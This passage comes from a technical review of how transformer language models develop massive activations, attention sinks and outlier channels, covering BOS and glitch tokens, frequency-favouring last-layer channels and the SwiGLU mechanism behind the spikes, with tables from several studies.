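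These experiments measured attention, not massive activations. The two usually occur on the same tokens, but a model can have attention sinks without massive activations. Still, the results would explain why the massive activations in Gemma-7B depend on BOS. Barbero and colleagues found that removing BOS also makes the model's attention much more evenly spread. Both observations would follow if Google put BOS at the start of every training window, though this is an inference from the model's behavior.

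For the models trained with BOS always at the start of the text, the experiment cannot show whether the sink depends on BOS itself or on BOS being in first position. Putting BOS in the middle of a text would help to separate the two.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) studies a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. Most next tokens in the task depend only on the current token, but certain trigger tokens require the model to copy an earlier one. When the training data had no BOS token, the first token did not become a sink, and trigger tokens and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead. This result may not carry over to deep models, because a one-layer model has no earlier layer in which the first token could acquire a distinctive vector. It does show that a sink can form on an informative token with a specific function in the task, such as a trigger token.

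### Unknown and under-trained tokens

BOS, the unknown placeholder and "glitch tokens" differ in content and in how often they occur in training, though discussions of odd tokens often mention them together. BOS has no content of its own and is extremely common in training for models that use it.

The unknown placeholder, unk, stands for characters that the tokeniser cannot represent. It has no content either, but many models rarely encounter it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists it among the special tokens that often go untrained. One likely reason is that many tokenisers, including those of the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families, have an entry for every possible byte, so they can encode an unfamiliar character byte by byte and have little need for a placeholder.

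Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that appear rarely or never in the model's training data. They often have recognisable content. For example, "TheNitrome" in the GPT-2 tokeniser is part of the username "TheNitromeFan". Glitch tokens arise because developers build the tokeniser separately, often from different text, so a string can be common enough there to get its own token but be almost absent from the model's training data. A prompt that contains one can lead to garbled or unrelated output. *GlitchMiner* (2024) reports, citing earlier work, that glitch tokens can also cause large deviations in a model's internal activations, but this is a much broader claim than that they carry massive activations.

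Land and Bartolo detect under-trained tokens partly by the size of their embeddings, the vectors that the lookup table supplies. In models with separate tables for input and output, the input embedding of a token that never appears in training stays close to its initial value, which is typically small, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. They select the 2% of vocabulary entries that look most likely to be under-trained and prompt the model to repeat each one. An entry counts as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. They do not expect the embedding test to flag BOS, because it appears in the input all the time, even though the model never has to predict it.

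No study seems to have measured massive activations on unk separately. The link is inferred from the first-position test, which covered whole vocabularies and found that 98% or more of tokens spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the few exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings were still close to their initial values. An untrained unk would also have an embedding close to its initial value, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to whether it spikes.

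However, being under-trained does not by itself prevent a spike. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Only 300 of that model's 128,256 entries failed to spike in the first-position test, so at least 256 of the 556 must have spiked. This can happen because, with normalisation, a small embedding is not enough to prevent a spike.

The Qwen figures are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, 2,477 entries did not spike, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 under-trained tokens in the older Qwen1.5 32B, whose vocabulary is about the same size. The similarity could be a coincidence, because these are different models and the totals do not show whether the same entries are involved. In Qwen3 8B, whose vocabulary is also about that size, only 106 entries failed to spike, so whether an entry spikes does not depend only on the text it stands for.

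All of this concerns tokens in first position. For glitch tokens inside a prompt, *GlitchProber* (2024) offers indirect evidence from Llama 2. It compares 6,425 prompts containing glitch tokens with the same number containing normal tokens. Attention values in some heads and the states of the feed-forward blocks were more widely dispersed with glitch tokens. The paper does not report measuring massive activations. If glitch tokens regularly carried them, we would expect less dispersion, because spike tokens have nearly identical vectors after normalisation. This is weak evidence that glitch tokens are not spike tokens as a class.

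*When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) comes closest to measuring extreme values directly on empty placeholders, but it examines a different kind of language model, one that receives a graph (a set of linked items) as a series of tokens alongside the text. One such model, LLaGA, reserves a fixed number of places for an item's neighbours and fills any unused places with padding tokens. Many of the graph tokens with extreme values in the relevant channels were padding. But the extreme values also tended to occur near the beginning of the series, so it is hard to say whether the emptiness of these tokens or their early position is responsible.

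### Why a token with little content suits the role

When a token carries a massive activation, normalisation nearly erases its ordinary values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors of different spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors differed before the spike layer, but their similarity was close to 1 after it. "Summer" and the first full stop are therefore almost indistinguishable in the middle layers.

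Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why the extreme values appear on punctuation and words that carry little meaning. Making a full stop unreadable loses little information, but losing a name or "not" could change the meaning of the whole sentence.

The first token can be a meaningful word, such as a name or "not", so its extreme values need a different explanation. They point out that it is the only token available at every position in the sequence, which makes it a convenient place to store something that all tokens need. They also suggest that a model could avoid losing the first token's content by copying what later tokens need from it in the first few layers, before the extreme values appear. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by blocking attention to the first token in those layers only and checking whether the model can still identify the first word.

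The loss may also be temporary, because the ordinary values of "Summer" can remain in the residual stream alongside the extreme ones and should become readable again once the late blocks cancel the extreme values.

Vision transformers provide some of the better evidence that content matters. Their patches can all attend to one another, so being first gives a patch no special advantage. According to Su, Zhang and colleagues, attention sinks in these models tend to form on uniform background patches. But these patches are also concentrated near the edges of the image, so this evidence doesn't completely rule out position either.

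The spikes on digits in LLaMA2-70B are harder to explain by a lack of meaning. The "2" in a year is part of the date's meaning, unlike a comma. It may still tell the model little, because the first digit of a recent year is almost always 2 and so is easy to predict. But predictability can't explain every spike, because the first token of a text is the most reliable spike token and has nothing before it from which a model could predict it.

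### What "meaningless" describes

Among the tokens that spike, a line break is meaningless and "of" nearly so, but "Summer" and the tens of thousands of other vocabulary entries that spike in first position are not. Whether special markers are meaningless is debatable. Su, Zhang and colleagues class BERT's classification marker as a token with little information, but they also say the model gathers the meaning of the whole input there, so a marker that enters the model with no meaning may have a good deal by the end.

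A massive activation has nearly the same value whatever the text, so it carries almost no information about what the text says. But the model still depends on it. If researchers set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's predictions collapse.

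## Are outliers that appear on almost every token a different phenomenon?

The explanations for massive activations concern particular tokens, such as a first token that can attend only to itself or a full stop whose content the model can do without. They don't explain outlier channels, which are large on most tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied such channels in the last layer, just before the model makes its prediction. They concluded that the channels usually push the model towards common words.

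### Outlier channels in the last layer

The researchers gave eight models the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the last-layer vector from which each model predicts the next token. They ranked all the values in these vectors by magnitude and called the top 1% extreme. A channel counts as an outlier if its median value is extreme, so it must be extreme on at least half of the passages. At most 2% of a model's channels can meet this relative standard, but those that did are also large in absolute terms, on average about 9 to 29 standard deviations above the mean magnitude.

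Macocco and colleagues list four differences from last-layer outlier channels: massive activations are tied to certain tokens or positions, far more extreme, fewer, and clearest in the middle layers. Most last-layer outlier channels are not outliers in earlier layers. The researchers found no massive activations in the last layer. If they checked only the vectors at the end of each passage, they would have missed any on the first token, but late blocks usually cancel those anyway.

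### Keeping only these channels, or removing them

To find out what the channels do, the researchers zeroed them in one test and all the other last-layer channels in another.

| Model | Outlier channels | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Distinct tokens without them | Distinct tokens with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
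| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
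| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

With only its 36 outlier channels, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. OLMo-2-13B did so for 21,532, and Llama 3 8B mostly predicted "in", commas, brackets and "and". Losing nearly all its channels doesn't by itself make a model do this. With 36 random channels instead, Pythia-12B predicted about 7,250 different tokens and was almost never right.

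Guessing common words is a sensible fallback because the ten most frequent tokens make up about 23–25% of English Wikipedia, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). In the test passages, "the" and "a" alone were the right answer 7.5% of the time, so a fixed guess could be about as accurate as the outlier channels on their own.

Removing the outlier channels lowered the accuracy of the first five models in the table by between 5 and 18 percentage points. Removing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without the outlier channels, these five models also predicted a wider range of tokens. On logarithmic scales, the slope of Pythia-12B's predictions against token frequency fell from 1.35 to 0.74. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions rise in proportion to frequency, so the full model over-predicts common tokens and the altered model under-predicts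 them.

The other three models don't fit this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier channels hardly affect accuracy because their contributions to the favoured tokens add up to nearly zero. StableLM 2 12B loses a lot of accuracy without them, but its predictions become less varied. Outlier channels therefore commonly favour frequent words, but not in every model that has them.

### How a rarer word still wins

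The model turns its last vector into a prediction with the unembedding matrix, which holds one weight per channel for every vocabulary entry. The score of a token t, called its logit, is the sum over all d channels of the channel's value c times the token's weight u:

logit(t) = c₁u₁(t) + … + c_d u_d(t)

Each logit is a sum over channels, so Macocco and colleagues could separate the outlier channels' contribution from that of the others. When Pythia-12B predicts a favoured token such as "the", its 36 outlier channels add about 5 to the logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 channels together. When softmax turns the logits into probabilities, an extra 5 multiplies a token's probability by about 150 relative to a token that gains nothing.

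The outlier channels keep favouring common words even when a common word would be wrong, and the other channels have to outweigh them. The researchers found this by looking at tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without the outlier channels, such as "States". When Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outlier channels added about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States", but the other channels outweighed this. The other four models with the frequent-word pattern behaved in the same way, except that in OLMo-2-13B the outlier channels lower both logits but lower those of common words less, which has the same effect after softmax. The researchers therefore compare the outlier channels to a constant term that the rest of the network has to work around.

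### Is the push towards common words really constant?

Every passage in that experiment was 100 words long, so it could not show whether the push depends on the amount of context. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured this in a different way. Instead of single channels they looked for a direction, a fixed mixture of channels, whose logits reproduce the frequencies of tokens in a large text collection. They found one in all the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models they examined. They then measured how far each final vector extends along this direction and called the result λ. A prediction takes the form

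probability of t ∝ (frequency of t)^λ × (support for t from the context)

If "the" is 1,000 times as common as another word, it has a 1,000-fold head start when λ is 1, about a 32-fold head start when λ is 0.5 and none when λ is 0.

In Llama models, λ was high at the beginning of Wikipedia passages, fell quickly and then levelled off. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens of a passage, and when they joined two unrelated articles, it jumped at the join. The push therefore depends on how informative the context is. It can still be roughly constant after 100 words, because much of the fall in λ happens before then. Neither study measured how much of the frequency direction lies in the outlier channels.

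This kind of adjustment is also called *confidence regulation*. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes feed-forward neurons that move the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies. Liu and colleagues argue that these neurons work by writing into the frequency direction. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether the neurons and the outlier channels are part of the same mechanism.

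The push towards common words can also do harm. When Liu and colleagues reduced λ by 35% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model made 14.3% fewer errors on school mathematics problems. In one problem, the unmodified model had wrongly chosen a comma where the rarer word "invited" led to the right answer. All nine models they tested improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant, and picking the best of several settings makes an improvement more likely to appear by chance.

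### Where the large values come from

Because the last-layer outlier channels are large on most inputs, Macocco and colleagues looked for their source in the model's fixed weights. They decomposed the output matrix of the last feed-forward block into its main directions and marked the channels where each direction has unusually large entries. In the second-strongest direction of Pythia-12B, 25 of the 43 marked channels were outlier channels, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The outlier channels also had 16 of the 52 unusual gains and 20 of the 39 unusual biases in the final normalisation. In Llama 3 8B and OPT-13B, only the feed-forward matrix seemed to matter. These overlaps show where the large values could come from, but the researchers did not change the weights to confirm it.

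Pythia-12B favoured common words before it had these channels. After 500 training steps it had one outlier channel, and removing it made no difference to accuracy, but the model already over-predicted "the", "and" and "of". It had 22 outlier channels after 3,000 steps and 42 after 5,000, though only 12 of those 42 were among the 36 present at the end of training. Removing the outlier channels lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at step 3,000 and by 8.7 points at the end of training. In smaller Pythia models, Liu and colleagues found that the frequency direction formed within a few hundred steps. These results suggest that a model first spreads frequency information over many channels and later concentrates part of it in a few.

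The first 600 training steps of one GPT-2-scale model show how a single channel might acquire this role. The model had 768 channels and no output bias, which could otherwise have stored token frequencies directly. By chance, the starting vector for "the" had a value of −3.7 in channel 275. Since "the" made up 3.4% of the training text, this gave channel 275 one of the averages furthest from zero.

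In the first step, tokens that often follow "the", which were mostly common tokens, gained negative output weights in channel 275. In the second step, feed-forward neurons could make common tokens more likely by pushing the channel further down, and 98% of its values moved that way. The channel was now negative on nearly every input, which strengthened the negative output weights of common tokens in general.

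By step 600, a mixture of channels 275, 360 and 573 could reproduce the token frequencies almost exactly, with a loss of 7.73 against a best possible 7.66. Channel 360 favoured tokens that begin a document, and channel 573 favoured pieces from the middle of a word. Similarly, in a toy model with two channels, when one channel started with the same large value for every input, only that channel learned the frequencies. A direct test in the larger model would be to give "the" an ordinary starting value in channel 275 and see whether another channel learns the frequencies instead.

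### Frequency of the tokens a model reads

An earlier explanation also involved token frequency, but for the tokens a model reads rather than those it predicts. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied BERT and RoBERTa. In BERT-base, the magnitudes of channels 308 and 381 correlated with how common the input token was in the training text, much more strongly than those of random channels. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for channel 308 and in the middle layers for channel 381. Zeroing both channels reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while zeroing two random channels had no effect.

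Without these channels, BERT predicted common tokens more often, whereas newer models predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different model types and definitions may explain this. Where the channels were removed probably matters too. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them in every layer, which must also have damaged the model's representation of the context, and a model with little usable context defaults to predicting common words. Zeroing the channels only in BERT's last layer would test this explanation.

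Puccetti and colleagues then tested whether token frequency causes the outliers. They trained three small BERT models from the same starting weights. With a separator token after every sentence, removing the most important outlier channel lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. With about a tenth as many separators, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third model, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones, and removing any single outlier channel lowered accuracy by no more than 2.4 points.

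The third result supports the frequency explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that the altered text also produced a worse model. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because the model with fewer separators had a more damaging outlier. The researchers suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one. They also found outlier channels in a vision transformer but none in a protein model or an audio model, which they attribute to the very small vocabularies of those two models. But a vision transformer reads image patches and has no vocabulary, so skewed word frequencies cannot be the only cause.

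### Which findings carry over to massive activations?

Some models have outlier channels without massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines channels that stay large on most tokens across the layers. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has a learned parameter that serves as an attention sink. It has outlier channels but no massive activations on real tokens. In Qwen3-Next, which has a gate on its attention output, activations in the residual stream never exceed 38.5, yet channel 1572 is consistently larger than the others. Explaining massive activations by attention sinks therefore doesn't explain outlier channels.

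The two kinds of outlier can share a channel. In Qwen3-235B, channel 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens, so the separation found in the two LLaMA2 models does not hold for every model.

Both kinds of outlier may serve a common function through normalisation, because a very large entry of either kind shrinks the rest of the vector. Qiu and colleagues found that the learned gains on outlier channels are often tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so the large entry itself nearly disappears too. In Pythia-12B, however, many of the last-layer outlier channels have unusually high gains and contribute directly to the prediction. Their role in predicting frequent words therefore may not extend to outlier channels in earlier layers.

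Token frequency also doesn't explain the massive activations on first tokens, because both rare and common tokens spike in that position in the tested Llama and Qwen models. The closest parallel is in BERT, where tokens with large values in the outlier channels also tend to receive attention from most other tokens. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed those channels, this attention pattern disappeared in the example they plotted.

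The two kinds also differ in how much their values depend on the text. A massive activation has nearly the same value in every passage. A last-layer outlier channel is large on almost every token, but in many of these channels the value correlates with the frequency of the token the model is about to predict. Most ordinary channels show almost no such correlation.

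## How does a token acquire an extreme activation?

In LLaMA2-7B, the vector of "Summer" enters the second layer with ordinary values and leaves it with one above 2,000. Early attention blocks turn the vector of a first token towards a particular direction, and the feed-forward block of the spike layer responds to that direction with huge outputs in a few channels. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers until a late block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. Most studies agree on this sequence for Llama-type models, but they disagree about what in the token's vector sets off the spike, and three papers from 2026 give different explanations.

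### A token that can attend only to itself

Llama models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, but a token's input vector doesn't indicate whether it is first. The first token is still distinguishable because it can attend only to itself.

For most tokens, an attention head outputs a mixture of value vectors that changes with the prompt. For the first token, softmax receives a single score and always turns it into a share of 1, so the head outputs the token's own value vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write the output of the whole attention block as

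attention(h) = W₁h + W₂h + … + W_H h = Wh

Here h is the normalised vector of the first token, and each of the H matrices combines the value and output weights of one head. Their sum W is the same in every prompt. The researchers argue that W steers nearly every first token towards one trigger direction that the spike layer is sensitive to. Their main evidence is the vocabulary test, in which at least 98% of entries spiked when placed first.

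In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied how the first attention layer separates the first token from the others. In LLaMA2-7B, a token's query and key are nearly orthogonal in this layer, so the heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. A later token therefore receives mostly other tokens' value vectors, while the first token receives its own. After this layer, a flat boundary can separate the vectors of first tokens from those of later tokens. Neuron 912 in the first layer's feed-forward network separated them perfectly.

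### How full stops and line breaks get there

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, full stops and line breaks tend to attend to themselves because of the learned gains in RMS normalisation. Without the gains, every normalised vector would have the same length. The gains stretch some channels more than others, and the embeddings of full stops and line breaks point almost exactly along the channels stretched most, so these tokens have unusually long vectors.

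A longer vector can make a token attend more to itself. If the vector's length doubles, the token's query scores against other tokens' keys double, but its score against its own key quadruples, because both the query and the key have doubled. If that score is positive, the token can then put nearly all of its attention on itself after softmax, whatever came before it. The attention output is then close to the fixed map W applied to the token's own vector, and the full stop moves towards the same trigger direction as "Summer".

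This can't be the whole explanation. The two full stops in the summer and winter sentence start from the same embedding, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first spikes. If self-attention did not depend on the earlier text at all, the second should spike too.

### Why the output grows with the square

Llama-type models use a gated feed-forward block called SwiGLU:

FFN(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

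The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a single hidden unit i, with gate weights gᵢ and linear weights uᵢ, the activation is

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

Suppose the gate input gᵢ·h and the linear input uᵢ·h are both 2. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the product is about 3.5. If both inputs rise to 20, the product is about 400, because SiLU(20) is practically 20. A tenfold increase in the inputs therefore increases the output about 114-fold.

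Both inputs rise together if gᵢ and uᵢ point in nearly the same direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found such pairs in the hidden units that feed the spiking channels of LLaMA2-7B. These units also have unusually large output weights into those channels, which amplify the product further.

The general result follows from treating SiLU(z) as equal to z, which is nearly true for large positive z. If w_ki is the weight from hidden unit i to output channel k, the output in that channel becomes

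y_k ≈ Σᵢ w_ki (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀU_k h, with U_k = Σᵢ w_ki gᵢuᵢᵀ

So every output channel is a weighted sum of products of two input entries. For the spiking channels of LLaMA2-7B, the symmetric part of U_k has one eigenvalue, λ_k, that is far larger than all the others. Keeping only that eigenvalue and its unit eigenvector s gives

y_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

The eigenvector s is the trigger direction. Normalisation fixes the length of h at √d if the gains are counted as part of the weights, so s·h equals √d times the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors, and

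y_k ≈ λ_k d cos²θ

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so a vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 and produces an output of about λ_k. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 produces 1,024 λ_k, and a perfectly aligned one produces 4,096 λ_k. The token's vector therefore doesn't need to be large when it enters the block to produce an extreme activation, as long as it points in the right direction.

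This formula explains several regularities. The spiking channels have nearly the same s, so they spike together, and the ratio of channel k's activation to channel j's is λ_k/λ_j whatever the token. Most tokens don't spike, because their vectors are far from s. The matrices U_k are exceptionally large only for the spiking channels, and only in the blocks that introduce or remove the spikes.

However, a vector pointing exactly away from s would not cause a spike in the real block, because its gate inputs would be strongly negative and SiLU would turn them into almost zero. The formula predicts the same spike for opposite vectors because it contains a square.

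Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) traced the extreme values operation by operation in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, the values first appear in the product of the two factors, before W_down is applied, as the derivation predicts.

Squaring makes the amplification efficient, but extreme activations can arise without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of their seven-billion-parameter model with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an older, ungated design that uses the GeLU function. It was still 688 when each feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one.

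### Through the middle layers and out again

Once the spike is in the residual stream, it persists without later blocks having to produce it again. Raman and colleagues tested this by removing the residual connections from every layer of LLaMA-13B. The extreme values disappeared from the middle layers and remained only near the beginning and the end, where blocks produce them directly. A model without residual connections is of little use for predicting text, so this result only shows where the values come from.

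The same researchers measured what the blocks add to the affected channels on the first token and averaged the results over 100 text samples. The table gives both values where two late layers contribute.

| Model | Channel | Added early | Added late | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788 | −300.50 | 299.75 | −0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1384 | −274.75 | 273.50 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 588 | −328.25 | 249.50 | −78.75 |
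| Llama 3.2 3B | 1016 | −303.25 | 262.50 | −40.75 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211.00 | 414.75 and 824.00 | 27.75 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 | −708.00 | 288.25 and 477.00 | 57.25 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −449.82 | 169.89 and 277.06 | −2.87 |
| GPT-2 | 506 | −388.98 | 159.61 and 243.73 | 14.36 |

(The remainders are simple sums. The GPT-2 model must be GPT-2-XL, the only size with more than 1,591 channels.)

In Llama 3.1 8B the two sides match to within 1%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the values in channel 458 are −9,057 early and 9,178 and 2,688 late. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two blocks add extreme values in this model, in layers 4 and 5. The early figure may cover only one of them, which could explain the apparent mismatch.

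Normalisation helps to explain how a late block can cancel the spike so reliably. Spike tokens are nearly identical after normalisation, so the late block receives almost the same input each time and can respond with a fixed output. But that input contains almost no information about the size of the spike, so what remains after the cancellation should vary from text to text as much as the spike itself does.

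*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers, but does not explain why. The cause could be the large outputs that cancel the spike.

In Gemma-2-2B, where the values keep rising with depth, normalising each block's output limits how much one block can add. A normalised entry can't exceed 48, the square root of the number of channels (2,304). In channel 334, the learned gain then multiplies the entry by typically about 6, so one block can add at most about 288. A value of 3,000 would therefore need contributions from at least eleven blocks.

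In hybrid models with few full-attention layers, the spike fades and returns before each of those layers. Su, Sun and colleagues followed all eight tokens of the summer and winter sentence through such models. The spikes appeared on "Summer" and the first full stop, the same tokens as in LLaMA2-7B. Tokens that were not attention sinks had neither clear spikes nor plateaus.

### What exactly sets off the spike?

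Sun, Canziani and colleagues published their account in March 2026. Besides analysing the weights, they ran 1,024 sentences of web text through LLaMA2-7B and compared the vector of gate inputs before and after SiLU. For spike tokens, SiLU hardly changed the vector's direction or length, which supports treating SiLU as the identity. They worked out the mechanism in detail in LLaMA2-7B and checked the early rise and late fall in their other Llama and Qwen models. They say these models share the general mechanism but differ in its details.

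*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, from May, gives a larger role to the normalisation just before the feed-forward block. Its main example is Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears at layer 7 for prompts from about ten tokens to over a thousand. Before that layer, normalisation produces vectors of similar length for the first token and the others. At layer 7, the first token's vector becomes much longer because more of it lies in channels with large gains. The feed-forward block then concentrates it in a few channels. The paper measures this concentration with a score equal to the kurtosis defined earlier divided by the number of channels.

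To separate the two causes, the researchers removed each component of layer 7 in turn. Without the normalisation, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, it still emerged in the middle layers, then faded. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation and that normalisation sets its size. The second result is better evidence that the block sustains the activation than that it generates it, because an activation that appears without the block must also have another source.

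The paper locates the spike layer in ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek families. Most of these locations are plausible, but it places the spike at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in the chat version, which is later than other studies find in the same or related models. Yona and colleagues put it in the second layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel* puts it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Raman and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B itself and report that the extreme values first appear in the first layer in all their models, although other measurements of LLaMA2-13B, one of those models, put the spike at layer 4. A model can also have more than one spike layer, as Qwen2.5-7B has two.

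*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, from October, attributes the trigger to a token's value in a single channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the researchers compared the inputs to the spike layer's feed-forward block for sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and below 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894.

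To test whether this channel controls the spike, they fed the block random vectors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest entry into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. Larger entries in channel 894 also gave larger spikes, from about 40 with the lightest-tailed distribution to about 400 with the heaviest.

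The accompanying proof varies the value x of one input channel and holds all other channels fixed. As x grows, the gate input and the linear input of every hidden unit become proportional to x, and units with a negative gate weight for this channel switch off. The output therefore approaches x² times a fixed vector. For channels that trigger the spike with a large negative value, the signs are reversed. For channel 894, hidden unit 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients that determine this vector. No other channel's effect is as concentrated. The output weights of unit 1417 already have the shape of a massive activation, with a few very large entries.

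The researchers repeated the analysis in five more models and tested the identity assumption from March. If SiLU left the gate inputs unchanged, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1.

| Model | Spike layer | Gating channel | Value that triggers the spike | Main hidden units | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
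| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

(The table counts layers from 1; the channel and unit numbers are the published ones.)

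The paper concludes that the identity assumption is approximately valid only for LLaMA2-7B, and it clearly fails in the two Qwen models. But this comparison covers thousands of hidden units, while only one to three of them produce most of the spike. Other units with large negative gate inputs could lower both scores without affecting the spike. The square law depends on whether the main units' own gate inputs are large and positive, so measuring those inputs alone would show whether it still describes the Qwen models.

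### Is it one channel or a direction?

A gating channel is a special case of a trigger direction. If nearly all of s lies in one channel, s·h is practically the value of that channel, and the two accounts make the same prediction. If s is spread over many channels, a large value in a single channel can still cause a spike, but it isn't the only way to cause one.

One experiment suggests that other channels do matter. *Massive Activation Gating Channel* overwrote channel 894 on the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. At the channel's normal value of 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention. The share stayed near 89% down to a value of −2.5 and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. At −25, the massive activations had disappeared.

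But a value near zero is typical of tokens that don't spike. If channel 894 alone switched the spike on, setting it to zero should have removed the spike and reduced the attention. The first token's other channels may also push hidden unit 1417 towards producing a spike, so that a smaller spike remains until a strongly negative value in channel 894 closes the gate. Normalisation would make this smaller spike almost as effective as the original. Alternatively, the spike may have disappeared while the attention remained. Measuring the largest activation with the channel set to zero would distinguish between these explanations.

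The May account could explain where the value of 8.8 comes from. A large gain on channel 894 would enlarge that channel's value just before the feed-forward block, so normalisation, the gating channel and the square would be successive steps in one process. LLaMA2-7B is the best model for a direct comparison, since both the trigger direction and the gating channel are known for it. The comparison would only require checking how much of s lies in channel 310.

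The evidence for the hidden units is stronger than the evidence for the channel. Yona and colleagues had searched for the units in 2025 by a different method. They ranked the units by the size of their contribution to the BOS vector, set the top candidates to zero and kept those whose removal clearly shortened the extreme vectors. In LLaMA2-7B they found units 7890 and 10411, the same two that the October paper found. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct they found units 198 and 2427, which are also the main units of the DeepSeek model based on Llama 3.1 8B. With thousands of units to choose from, this agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It also suggests that the two Llama 3 models share a common origin.

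One result from Raman and colleagues is harder to explain. They set the extreme values to zero either in the product of the two factors or one step later, after W_down. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower for better predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.9 normally, 7.1 after the first intervention and about 21,600 after the second. If zeroing the products removed the spike, as the researchers say, it should have done about as much damage as removing the spike one step later. Perhaps the first intervention only made the spike smaller. A remaining value of 80, for example, would fall below their threshold of 100 but could still dominate the vector after normalisation.

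### GPT-2 finds the first token differently

GPT-2 can identify the first token without using attention, because it adds a learned, position-specific vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied what happens to this vector in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 768 channels.

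They passed the position vector p through the first layer's feed-forward network on its own and added the original:

effective position signal = FFN(p) + p

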